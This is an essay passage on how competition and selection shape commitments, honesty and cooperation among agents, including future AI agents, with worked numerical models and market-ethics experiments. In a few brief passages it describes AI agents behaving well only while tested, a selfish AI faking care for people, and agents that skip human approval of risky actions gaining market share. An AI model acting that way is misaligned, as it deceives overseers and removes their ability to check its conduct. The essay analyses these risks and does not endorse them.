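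The direction of the profitable distortion depends on the game. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 12 minus the total number of units they sell. Two profit maximizers each sell 4 units and earn 16. If one firm is known to value each sale as if it brought in an extra 3, it sells 6 units and its rival cuts back to 3. The aggressive firm then earns an actual profit of 18, and the rival earns 9.

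In a partnership, an agent may benefit from a distortion that makes it kinder. Suppose each partner's effort makes the other's more productive, so that an agent earns x · (1 + y) − x² when it puts in effort x and its partner puts in y. Two selfish partners each put in 1 and earn 1. Now suppose one of them has a conscience, which makes it value each unit of its own effort by an extra 0.75. It puts in 1.5, its partner responds with 1.25, and it earns 1.125. Two conscientious partners earn 1.75 each, while a selfish agent with a conscientious partner earns only 1.56. An agent therefore does better with a conscience whichever kind of partner it has, so conscientious agents take over.

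### Partners of the same kind

In these examples, a partner has to recognise the agent's disposition or remember its behaviour. Commitments can also spread among agents that do not recognise each other, if agents of the same type meet more often than they would by chance, a tendency called assortment.

The biologist William Hamilton stated the condition in 1964. A disposition to help spreads if

r · b > c

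Here c is what the helper loses, b is what the recipient gains, and r measures assortment. In a simple version, r is how much more likely a helper is than a non-helper to be paired with a helper. If r is 0.5, helpers receive help 50 percentage points more often than non-helpers, so they gain 0.5 · b relative to non-helpers and lose c.

Assortment, the tendency of committed agents to be paired with each other, can turn the handicap in the growth models into an advantage. Suppose committed agents give up one percentage point of growth per period to help their trading partners, and each partner they help grows three points faster. With random pairing, growth maximizers receive as much help as committed agents do, so the committed agents fall behind by one point per period. If committed agents are instead 50 percentage points more likely than growth maximizers to have a committed partner (r =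 0.5), they get ahead by half a point per period, whatever share of the population they make up.

Selection between groups follows the same rule. In a simple example, two cities have 100 agents each, with 80 committed agents in the first and 20 in the second. Honest trade helps everyone nearby, so growth maximizers grow by 40 percent in the first city and 10 percent in the second. Committed agents grow by 5 percentage points less than their neighbours. After one round, the committed share falls from 80 to 79 percent in the first city and from 20 to 19 percent in the second, but rises from 50 to almost 53 percent across both because the first city grew faster. This overall gain can't last if the cities stay sealed, because growth maximizers keep gaining share inside both. To sustain it, committed agents need to keep regrouping with one another or keep growth maximizers out.

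Helping similar agents also achieves nothing if they are the helper's main competitors. If the committed bookkeepers of one city refer clients to each other but compete for clients only with each other, every gain for one is a loss for another. Biologists showed in 1992 that the benefit cancels completely when competition is exactly as local as help. Cooperation spreads if agents help their own kind and compete with others.

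Help spreads more easily when the giver loses little by it. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, imagines foragers whose luck varies. One who finds more than she can use shares it with one who found nothing, and later he does the same for her. Both survive, while foragers who don't share die in their first bad season. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, as some studies of income suggest, then moving one unit from an agent with 100 to an agent with 1 raises the recipient's well-being about 69 times as much as it lowers the giver's. An r of less than 2 percent would then be enough for help to spread.

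Vallstrom expects evolving AIs to face the same pressure to cooperate, and suggests that advanced civilizations may see no point in settling whole galaxies, which would explain why astronomers haven't found any such civilizations. But the calculation doesn't apply to a race for growth. A rich agent may get little pleasure from its hundredth unit of resources, but if it reinvests at a constant rate of return, that unit adds as much growth as the first. And in Hanson's model of space settlement, a few lineages that kept expanding would be enough to fill the galaxies the others left alone.

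### *Homo moralis*

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) asked in *Homo Moralis* which preferences survive when agents can't observe one another's preferences at all. They found that selection favours a mixture of selfishness and a moral rule, which they write as

u = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

The agent's real payoff is π(x, y) when it does x and its partner does y. The other term, π(x, x), is what it would earn if its partner also did x. An agent that cared only about this term would follow something like Immanuel Kant's rule of acting as one would want everyone to act. The weight the agent gives to morality is κ, a number between 0 and 1. Under the model's conditions, the stable value of κ equals the degree of assortment, σ, and any type that behaves differently can be displaced.

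For example, suppose each unit of effort adds 1 to both partners' payoffs, and making effort x reduces an agent's own payoff by x². A selfish agent chooses an effort of 0.5 and a fully moral one chooses 1. In general, an agent chooses (1 + κ)/2. If σ is 0.2, agents in the stable population choose 0.6 and earn 0.84. A rare selfish newcomer earns 0.83, because one time in five it meets another selfish agent. A rare fully moral newcomer earns only 0.68.

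In this model, agents with too much morality lose, as do agents with too little. When partners meet at random, σ is zero and only selfishness is stable. The theorem predicts precisely how committed agents will fare, but the prediction depends on σ, which nobody has measured for markets of AI agents.

### Is a little concern enough?

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, the reply on the blog Nintil that relies on people being slightly unselfish, discusses one of Alexander's traps, a world in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks and kill anyone who objects. Its writer, Artir, imagines someone complaining about the rule at a family dinner. The relatives won't kill a member of their own family, and they agree with the complaint. The conversation spreads through families and friends until the rule collapses.

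Another of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm's pollution costs every farm a dollar a month, and a filter that stops it costs 300 dollars. An owner who installs one loses 299 dollars, and the other owners gain 999 between them. An owner who is 95 percent selfish, in the sense of valuing a dollar for someone else at 5 cents, counts that gain as about 50 dollars and doesn't buy the filter. He would buy it only if he valued other people's dollars at about 30 cents or more.

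Enforcing an agreement is different. Suppose every farm has promised to use a filter, and an owner can spend 20 dollars' worth of his time a month to make one polluter keep the promise. The other owners gain 998 dollars and the polluter loses 299, for a net gain of 699. The owner values other people's gains at 5 cents on the dollar, so this is worth about 35 dollars to him. He also saves a dollar himself, so he will do it.

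But the owner who keeps watch loses 19 dollars a month, and the owners who leave it to him don't. Artir's point explains how a population with some concern for others can cooperate today, but not why that concern would persist if selection favoured the owners who stayed at home. For it to persist, the concern has to bring in some return, as in Frank's model, or competition has to be weak enough for the 19 dollars not to matter.

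### Readable code and exact copies

Two features of software might make these mechanisms stronger among AI agents than among people. Agents could be inspected directly, which Bostrom expects to replace costly displays, and checking one agent would also cover its copies. If an audit cost 4,000 and the agent had 2,000 copies, each working for a different shop, the audit would cost 2 per shop. In the earlier example, that cost leaves about one cheat in twenty.

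But the inspection has to reveal the disposition. In an agent built on a neural network, most of what determines its behaviour is a huge table of numbers, and Hendrycks stressed in 2023 that even the developers don't fully know how their systems work. A client could test the agent's behaviour instead, but an agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. The client also needs proof that the agent at work is the one the auditor examined, with the same instructions. Even if the auditor found no theft, that wouldn't show whether the agent had a lasting commitment to honesty or a plan to be honest for ten years.

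Exact copying raises r. If two copies share a goal and don't care which of them achieves it, r is effectively 1, and either should help the other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Copies might cooperate even if each cared only for itself. *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), an interview, discusses a prisoner's dilemma between deterministic twins. Both twins do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Because the twins run the same program on the same inputs, if one cooperates, the other does too. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes cooperation rational, since neither twin causes the other's choice. Selection favors pairs that cooperate whichever side is right, because they get higher payoffs than pairs that defect.

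Copies working in different shops receive different inputs, so their choices will match less reliably. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. If copies make the same choice with probability q, cooperating copies do better on average than defecting ones when 3(2q − 1) > 1, which means q must be greater than two-thirds.

None of this favours good agents in particular. Copies of a ruthless agent can cooperate as smoothly as copies of an honest one. Human crooks often betray each other, which limits what they can do together, and exact copying would remove that weakness. A model's popularity doesn't create assortment either. If 60 percent of all agents are copies of one honest model and partners meet at random, every agent, honest or not, meets one of those copies 60 percent of the time, so the honest copies gain an advantage only if they seek each other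 out.

### Cooperation between AIs and people

Hendrycks accepts that evolution can produce cooperation but doubts that the mechanisms that made people kind to each other would make AIs kind to people. People return favours because they expect to need each other again, but a capable AI may eventually need very little from slower, more expensive humans. Kinship encourages kindness toward those who share one's traits, and AIs resemble each other more than they resemble people. Competition between groups could leave people worse off, since a group of only AIs might beat a mixed group that spent resources on its human members.

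In the bookkeeping example, shopkeepers could reward honesty because they controlled work worth 30 to an honest agent. Suppose human customers became so poor relative to AI customers that keeping their books was worth only 15 to an honest agent, though a cheat could still make 50 by emptying their accounts. G would fall to 5 while T stayed at 40, and honesty towards human customers would be more profitable than cheating them only if they trusted honest agents more than eight times as often as cheats.

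One critic of Hendrycks pointed out that "altruism" has two meanings. Biologists use the word for behaviour that lowers one's own reproduction and raises someone else's, while in everyday use it means caring about others for their own sake. Parents who look after their children are altruists only in the everyday sense. If people keep and copy the AIs that seem to care about them, caring could help an AI to spread. A selfish AI could fake caring, but only if it were patient, deceptive and aware of its situation, and people might remove selfish AIs before they became that capable.

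The critic also thought Hendrycks had underestimated selection between groups. Selfish agents can enter a group of altruists by pretending to be altruistic, or arise within it by mutation. AIs that could read one another's code would catch the pretenders, and AIs that checked their copies would produce few mutants. Groups of altruistic AIs could therefore keep selfish agents out and outgrow groups of selfish ones.

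This reply works well for relations among AIs, provided the code is readable, but it does less for people. A group whose members help one another and also support humans will grow more slowly than one whose members only help one another, unless the humans contribute enough in return. The first reply handles this better because people do the choosing. As long as human customers and owners decide which systems run, they have something to offer in exchange for care, but their position weakens as they hand over those decisions.

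### Goods that may come with competence

Some good things might survive because successful agents can't do without them, whether or not anyone is committed to them. Carlsmith discusses this possibility in his 2025 talk and in Forethought's *consciousness and competition*, an interview on the same ideas. He notes that even a world of growth maximizers would not be mindless. Real locusts and cancer cells are poor competitors in the long run, because they don't plan and can't build spaceships. The winners of a long competition would need to understand the universe very well, and they might keep changing their strategies instead of repeating one design everywhere.

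To Carlsmith, pleasure seems less likely to survive than consciousness, which may belong to every mind that models itself. Pleasure would survive if it were closely tied to agents getting what they want, but he isn't convinced that it is. Some people hope beauty will survive because well-made things, such as gazelles, are beautiful. Carlsmith answers that missiles aren't especially beautiful, and that factories aren't much more beautiful.

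His general reason for caution is that two things that usually go together tend to separate under strong selection for only one of them. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest person in the world is not the best player. Similarly, power and joy might go together in ordinary conditions but not among the agents best adapted to gaining power.

Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to the hope that very intelligent agents would discover what is right and want to do it. Even if moral truths exist and any superintelligence would feel drawn to them, selection would favour agents that felt this pull more weakly if they had any advantage. He compares this to a branch of mathematics in which mistakes made people more powerful. Selection for general intelligence would tend to correct the mistakes, but strong enough selection for power could produce minds that were excellent at the rest of mathematics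 and wrong in that branch. If competition ended before selection had greatly weakened moral motivation, the surviving agents might still act on what they had left.

The case that cooperation comes with competence is stronger than the same case for beauty, because the models explain how cooperation benefits an agent. But Carlsmith observes that being nice to useful partners is not the same as being nice to the weak.

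### Those who cannot repay

In all of these models, an agent benefits from a commitment through partners who trust it, work harder for it or share its disposition. Famine victims can't hire the agent as a bookkeeper, and farm animals and people not yet born can't refuse to deal with it. However much its help benefits them, the agent gains nothing under Hamilton's rule, because they don't share its disposition and can't give anything back.

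An agent's gifts might impress customers, as costly displays do. The agent would then give only where customers were watching, and only as much as it took to impress them.

Concern for the weak could also survive if it were inseparable from honesty towards partners. Human emotions may work this way, since a person with a strong sense of guilt can't easily stop feeling it towards strangers. An AI's owner might be able to separate the two by writing an instruction about honesty to clients and deleting one about famine relief.

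In the first example, the honest bookkeeper earned 28 per client and the cheat 22. If the honest agent gives a tenth of its earnings to famine relief, it keeps 25.2 and still grows faster than the cheat, but more slowly than an equally honest bookkeeper that gives nothing.

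## Slack: how the intensity of competition changes the outcome

How much the bookkeeper's gifts to famine relief set it back depends on the intensity of competition, meaning how strongly a small difference in performance affects who survives or grows. Suppose the gifts force the bookkeeper to charge 1 percent more than its rival, which grows by 10 percent a year. If enough clients choose the cheaper firm that the bookkeeper stops growing, its share of the two firms' business falls from half to a tenth in 23 years. If most clients don't notice the difference and the bookkeeper grows by 9.9 percent a year, the same fall takes about 2,400 years.

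Loose competition gives agents slack, which Mowshowitz, who brought the word into this debate, defined as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. The blog post *another look at slack* defends his definition and lists three ways a constraint can fail to bind: someone removes it, an agent has enough resources to cushion it, or the agent finds a way around it. An AI bookkeeper that must pay for its computing power every month gains slack if the supplier forgives the bill, if the bookkeeper has savings, or if it can move to a cheaper supplier. According to the post, removing a constraint can also destroy slack. If a city made every bookkeeper close on Sundays and then dropped the rule, each would have to open on Sundays to keep up with the others.

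Savings keep a generous firm alive, but it still loses market share while it spends them. It can keep its share only if small differences in performance don't determine which firms grow.

### An eye in three parts

In *Studies On Slack* (2020), Alexander imagines a planet of eyeless animals. An eye would need three parts, which have to evolve in order, each through its own series of rare mutations. Each part makes an animal eat 1 percent more food, and none is useful until all three are in place.

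An animal with a complete eye would outcompete everything around it, but an animal with only the first part of one is slightly worse off than its rivals. If the fittest always survive and the least fit always die, that animal dies before any descendant acquires the second part. Eyes can evolve only if slightly worse animals can go on breeding, for example while the survivors of a disaster spread across empty land, or in an isolated valley where a trait can take over by chance. Alexander thinks competition is still needed, because with no selection at all, a few animals might drift into having eyes, but the eyes would never spread.

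Eyes on Earth probably didn't evolve this way, since biologists think each stage was useful on its own, but honesty among bookkeepers could work like the imaginary eye. In the earlier example, shopkeepers handed over their accounts only when more than 40 percent of agents were honest. If honest agents also had to pay for a yearly audit, the first few would get nothing back for the money. In a fiercely competitive market, honest agents would disappear long before they made up 40 percent of the total. In a less competitive one, they might pass that threshold, and the business they gained would then cover the cost of the audits.

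On Alexander's second planet, a solar flare once an eon kills every animal without a magnetic shield. A shield costs 1 percent more food. If that means 1 percent fewer descendants, shielded animals will fall from 99 percent of the population to 1 percent in about 900 generations, long before the next flare. Mutation keeps a few shielded animals in the population. If one newborn in a million acquires a shield by mutation, selection and mutation balance when about one animal in 10,000 has one. A population of a million would then have roughly 100 survivors, and a population of 10,000 might have none. Alexander's "Evolution Czar" would order every animal to have a shield.

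Some precautions have the same structure. An AI agent that asks a human to approve its riskiest actions loses a little time every day, but the approval might prevent a disaster for everyone once in several decades. Before that happens, agents that never ask may have taken most of the market.

An eye needs slack only while it is evolving, because a complete eye spreads without it. A shield needs slack for as long as flares are a danger. Famine relief is even harder to sustain, because the giver never benefits from it the way a shield's owner benefits during a flare.

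### How much luck a handicapped type needs

In population genetics, a type reaches fixation when every member of the population belongs to it. Drift is random change in a type's share of the population, which occurs because some individuals happen to leave more descendants than others. As *Structural Drift* explains, drift doesn't change a type's share on average, but random fluctuations eventually bring it to either 100% or zero.

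The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the chance that a single newcomer's type reaches fixation. In the form that *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* gives, it is

u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

N is the number of individuals and s is the newcomer's advantage per generation, so s = −0.01 means a handicap of 1 percent. A newcomer with neither advantage nor handicap has a 1/N chance of becoming the ancestor of everyone, since all individuals are equally likely to do so.

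For a newcomer with a 1 percent handicap in a population of 100, the numerator is 1 − e^0.02, or −0.0202, and the denominator is 1 − e^2, or −6.39, so the chance is about 0.3 percent. In a population of 1,000, the denominator becomes 1 − e^20, or about −485 million, and the chance falls to about 4 in 100 billion.

| Population | No handicap | 1% handicap | 1% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.1% | 10.9% |
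| 100 | 1% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4 in 100 billion | 2.0% |

The last column applies to a growth maximizer that arrives among committed agents. It usually dies out by chance too, but if others like it keep arriving in a population of 1,000, the probability that one has taken over exceeds one half after 35 arrivals.

Suppose that committed agents and growth maximizers arrive equally often, and rarely enough that each newcomer's type has either taken over the population or died out before the next arrives. A population of 10 would then consist entirely of committed agents about 45 percent of the time. For a population of 100 the figure would be about 12 percent, and for a population of 1,000 about two billionths.

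In the growth models, both types started with half of everything, and the handicapped one always lost. Kimura's formula also has a version for any starting share, and *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* uses it for a type that starts at half. With a 1 percent handicap, such a type still wins 27 percent of the time in a population of 100. In a population of 1,000, it wins about once in 22,000 tries.

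In a population of N agents, a handicap has little effect when it is well below 1/N. Drift takes on the order of N generations to carry a newcomer to fixation, and over that time a handicap of c adds up to about N · c. If that total is far below 1, chance outweighs the handicap. A handicap of 0.1/N leaves a newcomer with 90 percent of the chance of fixation it would have had without one. A handicap of 1/N leaves it with 31 percent of that chance, and a handicap of 10/N leaves it with one part in 24 million.

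### Counting AI agents

Among a million competing AI agents, chance would outweigh a handicap only if the handicap were smaller than about one part in a million per generation. An agent that earned 100,000 dollars between rounds of copying could give away about ten cents before selection against it outweighed chance.

That calculation assumes all million agents are separate competitors. The relevant N is the effective population size. *From Bad to Good*, a simulation study of harmful mutations, defined this as the average number of individuals that produce offspring. A million running agents might all be copies of ten models. If ten companies decide which models get successors, N at that level is closer to ten, and a 1 percent handicap would have little effect on which model won.

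Each shopkeeper who runs a copy of a model can write instructions for it, drop the ones that lose money and imitate a neighbour's, so N for instructions could be in the hundreds of thousands. Luck therefore gives more protection to a commitment that developers train into a model than to one that each owner can add or delete. But a ruthless model could just as easily win the market by luck.

Eyes are more likely to evolve in large populations than the table suggests. *From Bad to Good* points out that Kimura's model assumes a lineage doesn't change again before it takes over the population or dies out. An animal with the first part of an eye might have a descendant with the second while both are still rare, and a large population contains more such animals at any moment. This helps only traits that become advantageous once they are complete.

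### Why the feared races mostly haven't happened

If small handicaps are so damaging in large populations, the human world, with billions of people and millions of firms, ought to look worse than it does. Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* goes through the fourteen cases in *Meditations on Moloch* and finds that most of the feared outcomes haven't arrived. Coffee doesn't regularly contain poison. Most employers pay more than the minimum wage, many families spend reasonable amounts on housing, and America's allies spend little enough on defence that the United States has long complained about it. Even people at the edge of subsistence have usually had some life outside work.

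Mowshowitz blames the pessimism on a habit of assuming perfect competition, in which anyone who refuses to make a sacrifice for an advantage must lose to someone who makes it. Economists use "perfect competition" for a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, full knowledge, no transport costs and no restrictions on trade. These conditions, which few real markets come close to meeting, push the price down to the cost of making one more unit and leave sellers nothing to spare.

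His list is a set of impressions and would not show slow losses. The giver that grows by 9.9 percent a year while its rival grows by 10 percent loses only about one percentage point of share in forty years. He also thinks that this record offers no protection against artificial general intelligence or any other very strong optimization process.

A market in AI agents could meet most of the textbook conditions for perfect competition. Agents can be copied until there are as many sellers as there are computers to run them. Those built on the same model sell nearly the same product, a new one can enter within minutes, and buyers' own agents can compare every offer. Transport costs are close to zero. People have had slack partly because of ignorance, distance and habit, which limit competition less when the sellers are software.

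Mowshowitz also suspects that people often give up slack to show others that they have done so, even when this makes them almost no more efficient. He says he hasn't justified this yet. If he is right, owners who judged their agents by results would have no reason to demand such sacrifices, so some slack might survive.

### Where AI agents might find slack

Some human sources of slack could carry over to AI agents. Monopoly looks the most promising in the near term, because training a leading model takes a great deal of capital. Alexander describes an airliner monopoly in which a rival who built a better aircraft factory could become enormously rich, but until it was finished would be worse off than people who had never started. Meanwhile, the incumbent can fund projects that take decades to pay off. Alexander's examples are Bell Labs, which invented the transistor while its parent company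 dominated American telephones, and Xerox's research centre, which developed the graphical user interface.

This kind of slack belongs to the owner, who may not use it for anything good. It can only help someone keep a commitment they already have. A commenter under the essay pointed out that a scientist with a secure job and no love of science will play video games, and that a monopolist may buy a yacht. An AI company with large profits could let its agents refuse dishonest clients, or it could just as easily pay bigger dividends.

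Governments can also protect firms by law. Alexander gives the example of the Japanese car industry, though he invites better-informed readers to correct him. Japan's tariffs gave Toyota time to develop better methods while its cars were still worse than American ones. Low American tariffs then let Toyota sell its improved cars in the United States, which forced American carmakers to learn from them. A government could protect careful AI agents in the same way, by admitting only licensed agents to its home market. Customers would pay higher prices for this protection, and would have to keep paying them if the protected agents never became better than their rivals.

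For most of history, distance protected weaker groups from stronger ones. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* mentions the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, who could go on hunting and gathering because farming peoples had no ships that could reach them. Alexander illustrates the effect of distance with the strategy game *Civilization*. Rome and China start side by side and have to be at full strength every turn, so neither can accept being 10 percent weaker next turn to be 100 percent stronger ten turns later. The Aztecs, alone across an ocean, can accept that trade every time, and they eventually cross the ocean and win. Agents on one computer network have no such distance to protect them. Agents in different star systems would, as in Shulman's scenario, though a faster rival could still take whatever the slower side hadn't reached.

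Abundance is the source of slack most people in rich countries know. Assadi, like Bostrom, thinks abundance may be temporary, because a population could keep growing after its wealth reaches a limit.

Assadi also describes a less obvious source of slack, rapid technological change. Technology changes before armies can adapt to it, and in the same way, selection can't finish spreading the best practice for one level of technology before the next level arrives. If technology one day stops advancing, selection will have enough time to finish. AI agents may face faster technological change than any human firm has, but their generations are also shorter. A 1 percent handicap takes a few hundred generations to move a market from an even split to nine to one, so if agents turn over every day, a technology that lasts two years gives selection enough time.

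### Groups that restrain their members

Slack would often benefit a whole population, but no member can create it by relaxing alone. Alexander gives the example of a researcher whose job is reviewed every year. By the first review, a colleague who writes trendy, useless papers will have five of them, while the researcher will be halfway through the first stage of something important.

Investors can sustain some projects until they become profitable. An inventor who could build a fusion reactor with 10 million dollars and ten years can raise the money by promising investors a share of the profits, whereas an animal with a partly evolved eye can't borrow food against its descendants' success. AI agents could also borrow, so competition needn't eliminate a commitment that becomes profitable only later. But investors expect a return. They might finance the costly early years of an honest bookkeeping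 firm, but they wouldn't finance its gifts or its private music.

Alexander's other answer is nested competition, in which groups compete with one another and each group sets rules for its members. A cell in a body would leave more descendants, in the short run, by multiplying like cancer. The body restrains its cells because almost all of them carry the same genes, damaged cells destroy themselves, and the immune system kills many of those that don't. Bodies that restrain their cells badly die young, so the rules have improved over many generations. Foxes that breed until they run out of rabbits have no such rules. Every fox would be better off if all of them bred less, but no fox can punish another for having a large litter.

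Nested competition works only if the group has shared rules, some way of punishing members who break them, and rivals with different rules, so that better rules can spread. Companies roughly meet these conditions. Suppose the agents in one firm steal each other's clients and the firm grows by 5 percent a year. A second firm stops the stealing with supervision that takes one percentage point off its growth, which leaves it growing by 9 percent a year. If the two firms start at the same size, the second is more than six times as large after fifty years. A group whose members show restraint could therefore outgrow one whose members don't, even if no member profits from its own restraint.

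Owners of AI agents could supervise them more closely than any employer can supervise people, because they can read an agent's messages, edit its instructions and delete it. Cooperation within a firm of AI agents might therefore be easy to maintain. Competition between firms favours restraint towards colleagues, but it favours restraint towards outsiders only when they can reward the firm, so close cooperation within a firm need not benefit anyone outside it.

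Selecting groups for a good result can also favour harmful ways of achieving it. Alexander recalls an experiment in which scientists selected insect colonies that kept their numbers low, hoping for smaller families, but the insects ate other insects' young instead. The results of that 1976 experiment on flour beetles were more mixed. Some colonies did eat more of their young, but others laid fewer eggs or matured more slowly. Similarly, a market that rewarded AI firms for receiving few complaints might favour agents that treated customers well, but also agents that were good at discouraging complaints.

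Nested competition also stops at the level of the whole world. Companies compete within a country and countries compete within the world, but our world doesn't compete with others. So a commitment that protects all of humanity against a rare disaster can't spread by helping worlds that have it outcompete worlds that don't.

### Making slack on purpose

Bostrom therefore wants people to control the conditions of competition. The crudest option he considers is to ban whatever threatens eudaemonic agents, such as the outsourcing of mental work, but a ban would forgo all the benefits of outsourcing. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds, so that people still outsource the tasks where it brings the greatest returns.

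A small tax can keep each group's share of capital constant. Suppose growth maximizers' capital grows by 10 percent a year and committed agents' capital by 9 percent. The state taxes the first group's capital each year and pays the proceeds to the second. If each group holds half of all capital, a tax of 0.5 percent lets both grow by 9.5 percent. If the committed agents hold only a tenth, a tax of 0.1 percent lets both grow by 9.9 percent. In general, the required tax rate equals the gap in growth rates multiplied by the committed agents' share of capital.

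A single country that did this would, as Bostrom warns, lose ground to countries that didn't, though perhaps very slowly. If committed agents made up a tenth of the country, it would grow by 9.9 percent against a rival's 10, the same slight handicap as the giver whose clients never notice its prices. If that growth takes a year, the country could ignore the handicap for centuries. If agents copy themselves so fast that it takes an hour, the country's share would fall from half to a tenth in about 100 days. Bostrom makes the same point when he says the long run may be quite short for uploads.

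The singleton he proposes instead could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers or a widely shared moral code that people enforced. He thinks it could leave most of life alone and permit experiments, as long as it could step in later if one turned dangerous. It could govern distant colonies by sending out only settlers with a basic desire to obey its laws, and by postponing settlement until it could verify that desire.

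Alexander reaches the same conclusion in *Meditations on Moloch*. He argues that a walled garden in one corner of the world eventually falls to whatever grows outside the wall, so he wants a "Gardener" over the entire universe to protect human values. He hopes people will build a superintelligence that shares those values before competition produces something else.

Assadi thinks three things could stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a lasting advantage for defenders, which would let a community safely ignore its competitors. If none of them appears, he argues, competition will drive the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Someone who gave each a 50 percent chance of failing to appear, given that the earlier ones had failed, would have to put the chance of such a future at 12.5 percent or more, leaving aside extinction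 and takeover by AI. Assadi wants to show how confident a person must be about at least one of the three to dismiss the danger, and he doesn't defend any particular numbers.

### The dangers of control

Carlsmith finds such control frightening. He writes that it could mean limits on reproduction, military power, new technology and settling space, and he compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said one of them would overthrow him. He warns that people who support strong control tend to imagine the version they like best, but may get one that is totalitarian, incompetent, stagnant, or as hostile to newcomers as a medieval guild.

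Bostrom himself ends his paper with the risk that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why such a regime might last. Unlike today's dictatorships, it would have no outside world, so its rulers would see no evidence that a better way of life was possible, and the regime could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

A singleton could also decay from within. Assadi cites Hanson's worry that organizations decay with age, as organisms do, and that a world government without competitors might perform worse and worse. Alexander's example of eyeless animals supports this worry, since they never evolve eyes when there is no selection among them. Selection could also continue inside the government. If officials, human or artificial, advance because they are skilled at gaining promotion, those who value power for its own sake will tend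 to reach the top, and there will be no rival government to defeat theirs.

Assadi raises another problem for anyone who plans to intervene. The more competition, rather than people's decisions, has shaped history, the less reason we have to expect that a decision to end competition would succeed.

Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least over agents that want growth for its own sake, but he doesn't offer a safe way to exercise that control.

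Assadi thinks that coordination among many powers may be more promising than a world government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot along each day. They policed the system themselves. AI could extend such arrangements if rivals jointly built machines to enforce a treaty, but each side would have to trust the shared code. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote nuclear warhead verification software that secretly cheated but looked sound to expert reviewers. The winning program changed how much data it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead.

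The fishers of Alanya also all wanted there to be fish the next year, whereas a growth maximizer would keep to an agreement like theirs only as long as it grew faster inside the agreement than outside it.

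## Evidence from people, firms and AI companies

The models take the size of a handicap as given. Economists have looked for such a handicap in real behaviour by putting people under competitive pressure in laboratories and by comparing firms with many rivals to firms with few.

Competition can make a city's bookkeepers less honest, either because honest firms lower their standards or because they lose clients to dishonest ones. The difference matters for repairing the damage, because a firm that lowered its standards to compete may still welcome a rule that binds everyone.

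*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), by the economist Andrei Shleifer, argues that firms in competitive markets have strong incentives to cut costs through child labour, tax evasion or corruption, because lower costs help them survive (as summarised by Sutter, Huber and colleagues in *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, 2019). Once one firm does so, its rivals face the same choice as Alexander's garment factory owner. But competition also makes countries richer, and Shleifer expected richer people to spend more on behaving well.

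### The price of a mouse

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment in which participants could take money and let a mouse die, or give up the money to save the mouse. Participants first watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. The mice in the experiment were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the experimenters bought and cared for the ones that participants saved.

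Some participants decided alone, once, whether to let a mouse die for 10 euros. Others bargained in pairs over ten rounds about how to divide 20 euros, and a mouse died if they agreed. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* describes a third group, which traded in markets of seven buyers and nine sellers. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46 percent took the money. In the pairs, 72 percent of the 36 sellers accepted 10 euros or less, and in the larger markets 76 percent did. Prices in the larger markets also fell over time, which Falk and Szech read as a further sign of moral decay.

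The falling prices were weak evidence. Sutter and colleagues had 640 students trade in groups of ten, with each buyer and seller dividing 21.40 euros. In half of the markets, every trade also cancelled a donation of the same size for measles vaccine. The students' scruples reduced the number of trades in those markets, but prices depended mostly on whether there were more buyers or more sellers. Falk and Szech's larger markets had two more sellers than buyers, so the sellers would have undercut one another even if no mouse had been at risk.

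Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, raised a more serious problem. Falk and Szech's lone participants decided once, while the traders had ten rounds, so either the market or the repetition could explain the gap. Bartling and colleagues tested the two separately on 666 students in Zurich. Each student could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but then the experimenters would not give 60 francs to a charity for a leprosy patient's surgery. The choice posed a real moral conflict for the students. Of 62 asked how others would judge taking the money, 61 expected disapproval.

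The table gives the percentage of students who were willing to cancel the surgery for 10 francs or less.

| | One decision | Ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| In a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made no detectable difference in either column. Repetition raised the percentage by about 30 points.

Part of that rise comes from how students were counted. Like Falk and Szech, Bartling and colleagues classified each student by the lowest price they accepted in any of the ten rounds, so accepting a low price once was enough to be counted as willing to cancel the surgery for that amount. Among students who decided alone and never changed their price, 41.5 percent would cancel the surgery for 10 francs or less, the same share as when students decided only once. Among those who did change it, 89.5 percent accepted such a price at least once, but only 42.1 percent accepted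 it in every round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a good choice in one round may have felt like permission to behave worse in another. Even when they used each student's median price, 57 percent would cancel the surgery, so the counting method doesn't explain the whole effect of repetition.

An agent that makes the same choice thousands of times has thousands of chances to lapse. A bookkeeping agent with a 99 percent chance of turning away each dishonest client would still have a 63 percent chance of accepting at least one of the first hundred.

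### "Someone else will"

One of Falk and Szech's explanations for their result, included in *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), is that traders can tell themselves that someone else will buy or sell if they don't. This excuse is false in most experimental markets because each person can trade only once, so a refusal usually prevents a trade.

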